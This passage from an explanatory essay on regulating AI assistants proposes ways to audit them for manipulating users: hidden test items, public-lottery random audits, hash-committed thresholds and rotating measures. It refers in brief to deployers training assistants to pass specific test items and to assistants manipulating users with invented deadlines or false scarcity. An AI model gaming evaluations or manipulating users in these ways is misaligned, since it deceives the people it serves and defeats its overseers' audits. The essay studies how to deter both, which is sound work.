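| Publish the rule and error rates, but not the test items | The items in current use | The items themselves, in private, with an independent expert | Retired items |
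| Audit at random | Who is next | The draw and whether auditors followed it | The draw, if it is public |
| Commit to a threshold and reveal it later | The threshold, for a fixed period | That nobody changed it | The same |
| Rotate measures | Which measure on a published list applies | That the measure was on the list and how the regulator chose it | The same, afterwards |

Hiding test items prevents a deployer from training its assistant to pass those particular items. Honest companies still have fair notice, because they know which conduct breaks the rule and how often the test is wrong.

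Random audits work even if companies know everything except which systems will be audited. Suppose a regulator audits 20 of 200 systems each quarter, and a deployer gains 10 a quarter by manipulating users. Each system has a one-in-ten chance of being audited, so if audits always detect manipulation, a fine above 100 deters it. The regulator can show that it isn't singling out its critics by publishing a numbered list of systems and choosing among them in a public lottery. If it holds the lottery after the quarter ends and audits stored conversations, nobody can prepare for the audit or leak the names beforehand.

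Audits also need repeating because the systems change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examined the terms of six companies that provide language models and found no contract that promised to keep a model stable or to announce changes. Four of the six say in their documentation that they redirect general model names to newer models over time. A certificate should therefore name a fixed version and have an expiry date. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) designs payments for customers who worry that a provider may quietly switch them to a cheaper model. The payments depend on accumulating evidence of quality and still work if the customer can leave at any time.

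The regulator can commit to a threshold without revealing it by writing it in a file and publishing the file's hash, a short code computed from the file that can't be used to recover it. At the end of the year it releases the file so that anyone can recompute the hash. If an official had changed the threshold from 1% to 0.9% to catch a particular company, the new hash wouldn't match the published one. The file must also contain a long random number, or outsiders could find the threshold by hashing every plausible value. The regulator should number its commitments and reveal all of them, because otherwise it could prepare several and release only the most convenient.

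A matching code proves that the threshold didn't change, but not that it was sensible or that the regulator measured the system correctly. It also doesn't give a company fair notice. A court might accept a hidden threshold for opening an inquiry but would have good reason to reject one for imposing a fine. As the worked example showed, a stricter public limit or a sliding scale can deter manipulation as well as a hidden threshold does.

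*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) helps explain when rotating measures is worthwhile. It studies an examiner that publishes several possible rules, one of which is the real one, and applicants who adapt only if they can satisfy all of them. Publishing a range for the threshold has little effect, because it only makes gaming somewhat harder. Publishing several different measures can help much more. In an artificial example designed to show this, accuracy was 88.4% with one rule, 94.5% with two possible rules and 99.2% with three. But in another simulation, the burden on deserving applicants fell at first as the number of possible rules grew, then began to rise.

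For manipulation, the regulator might list invented deadlines, false claims of scarcity and pressure to stay in a conversation, and pick one at random each quarter to examine closely. It should also measure at least one of them, the same one, every quarter. Otherwise nobody could tell whether manipulation had fallen or the regulator had just switched to a measure that gives lower numbers.

Keeping test items hidden is the hardest of these arrangements for a sceptical public to trust, because outsiders can't check whether the items are fair while they are in use. The regulator can retire a third of the items each year and publish those with every system's replies and the reviewers' labels. Outsiders could then recalculate the error rates and look for items that penalise honest answers. If they found many, companies sanctioned because of those items would have grounds to appeal.
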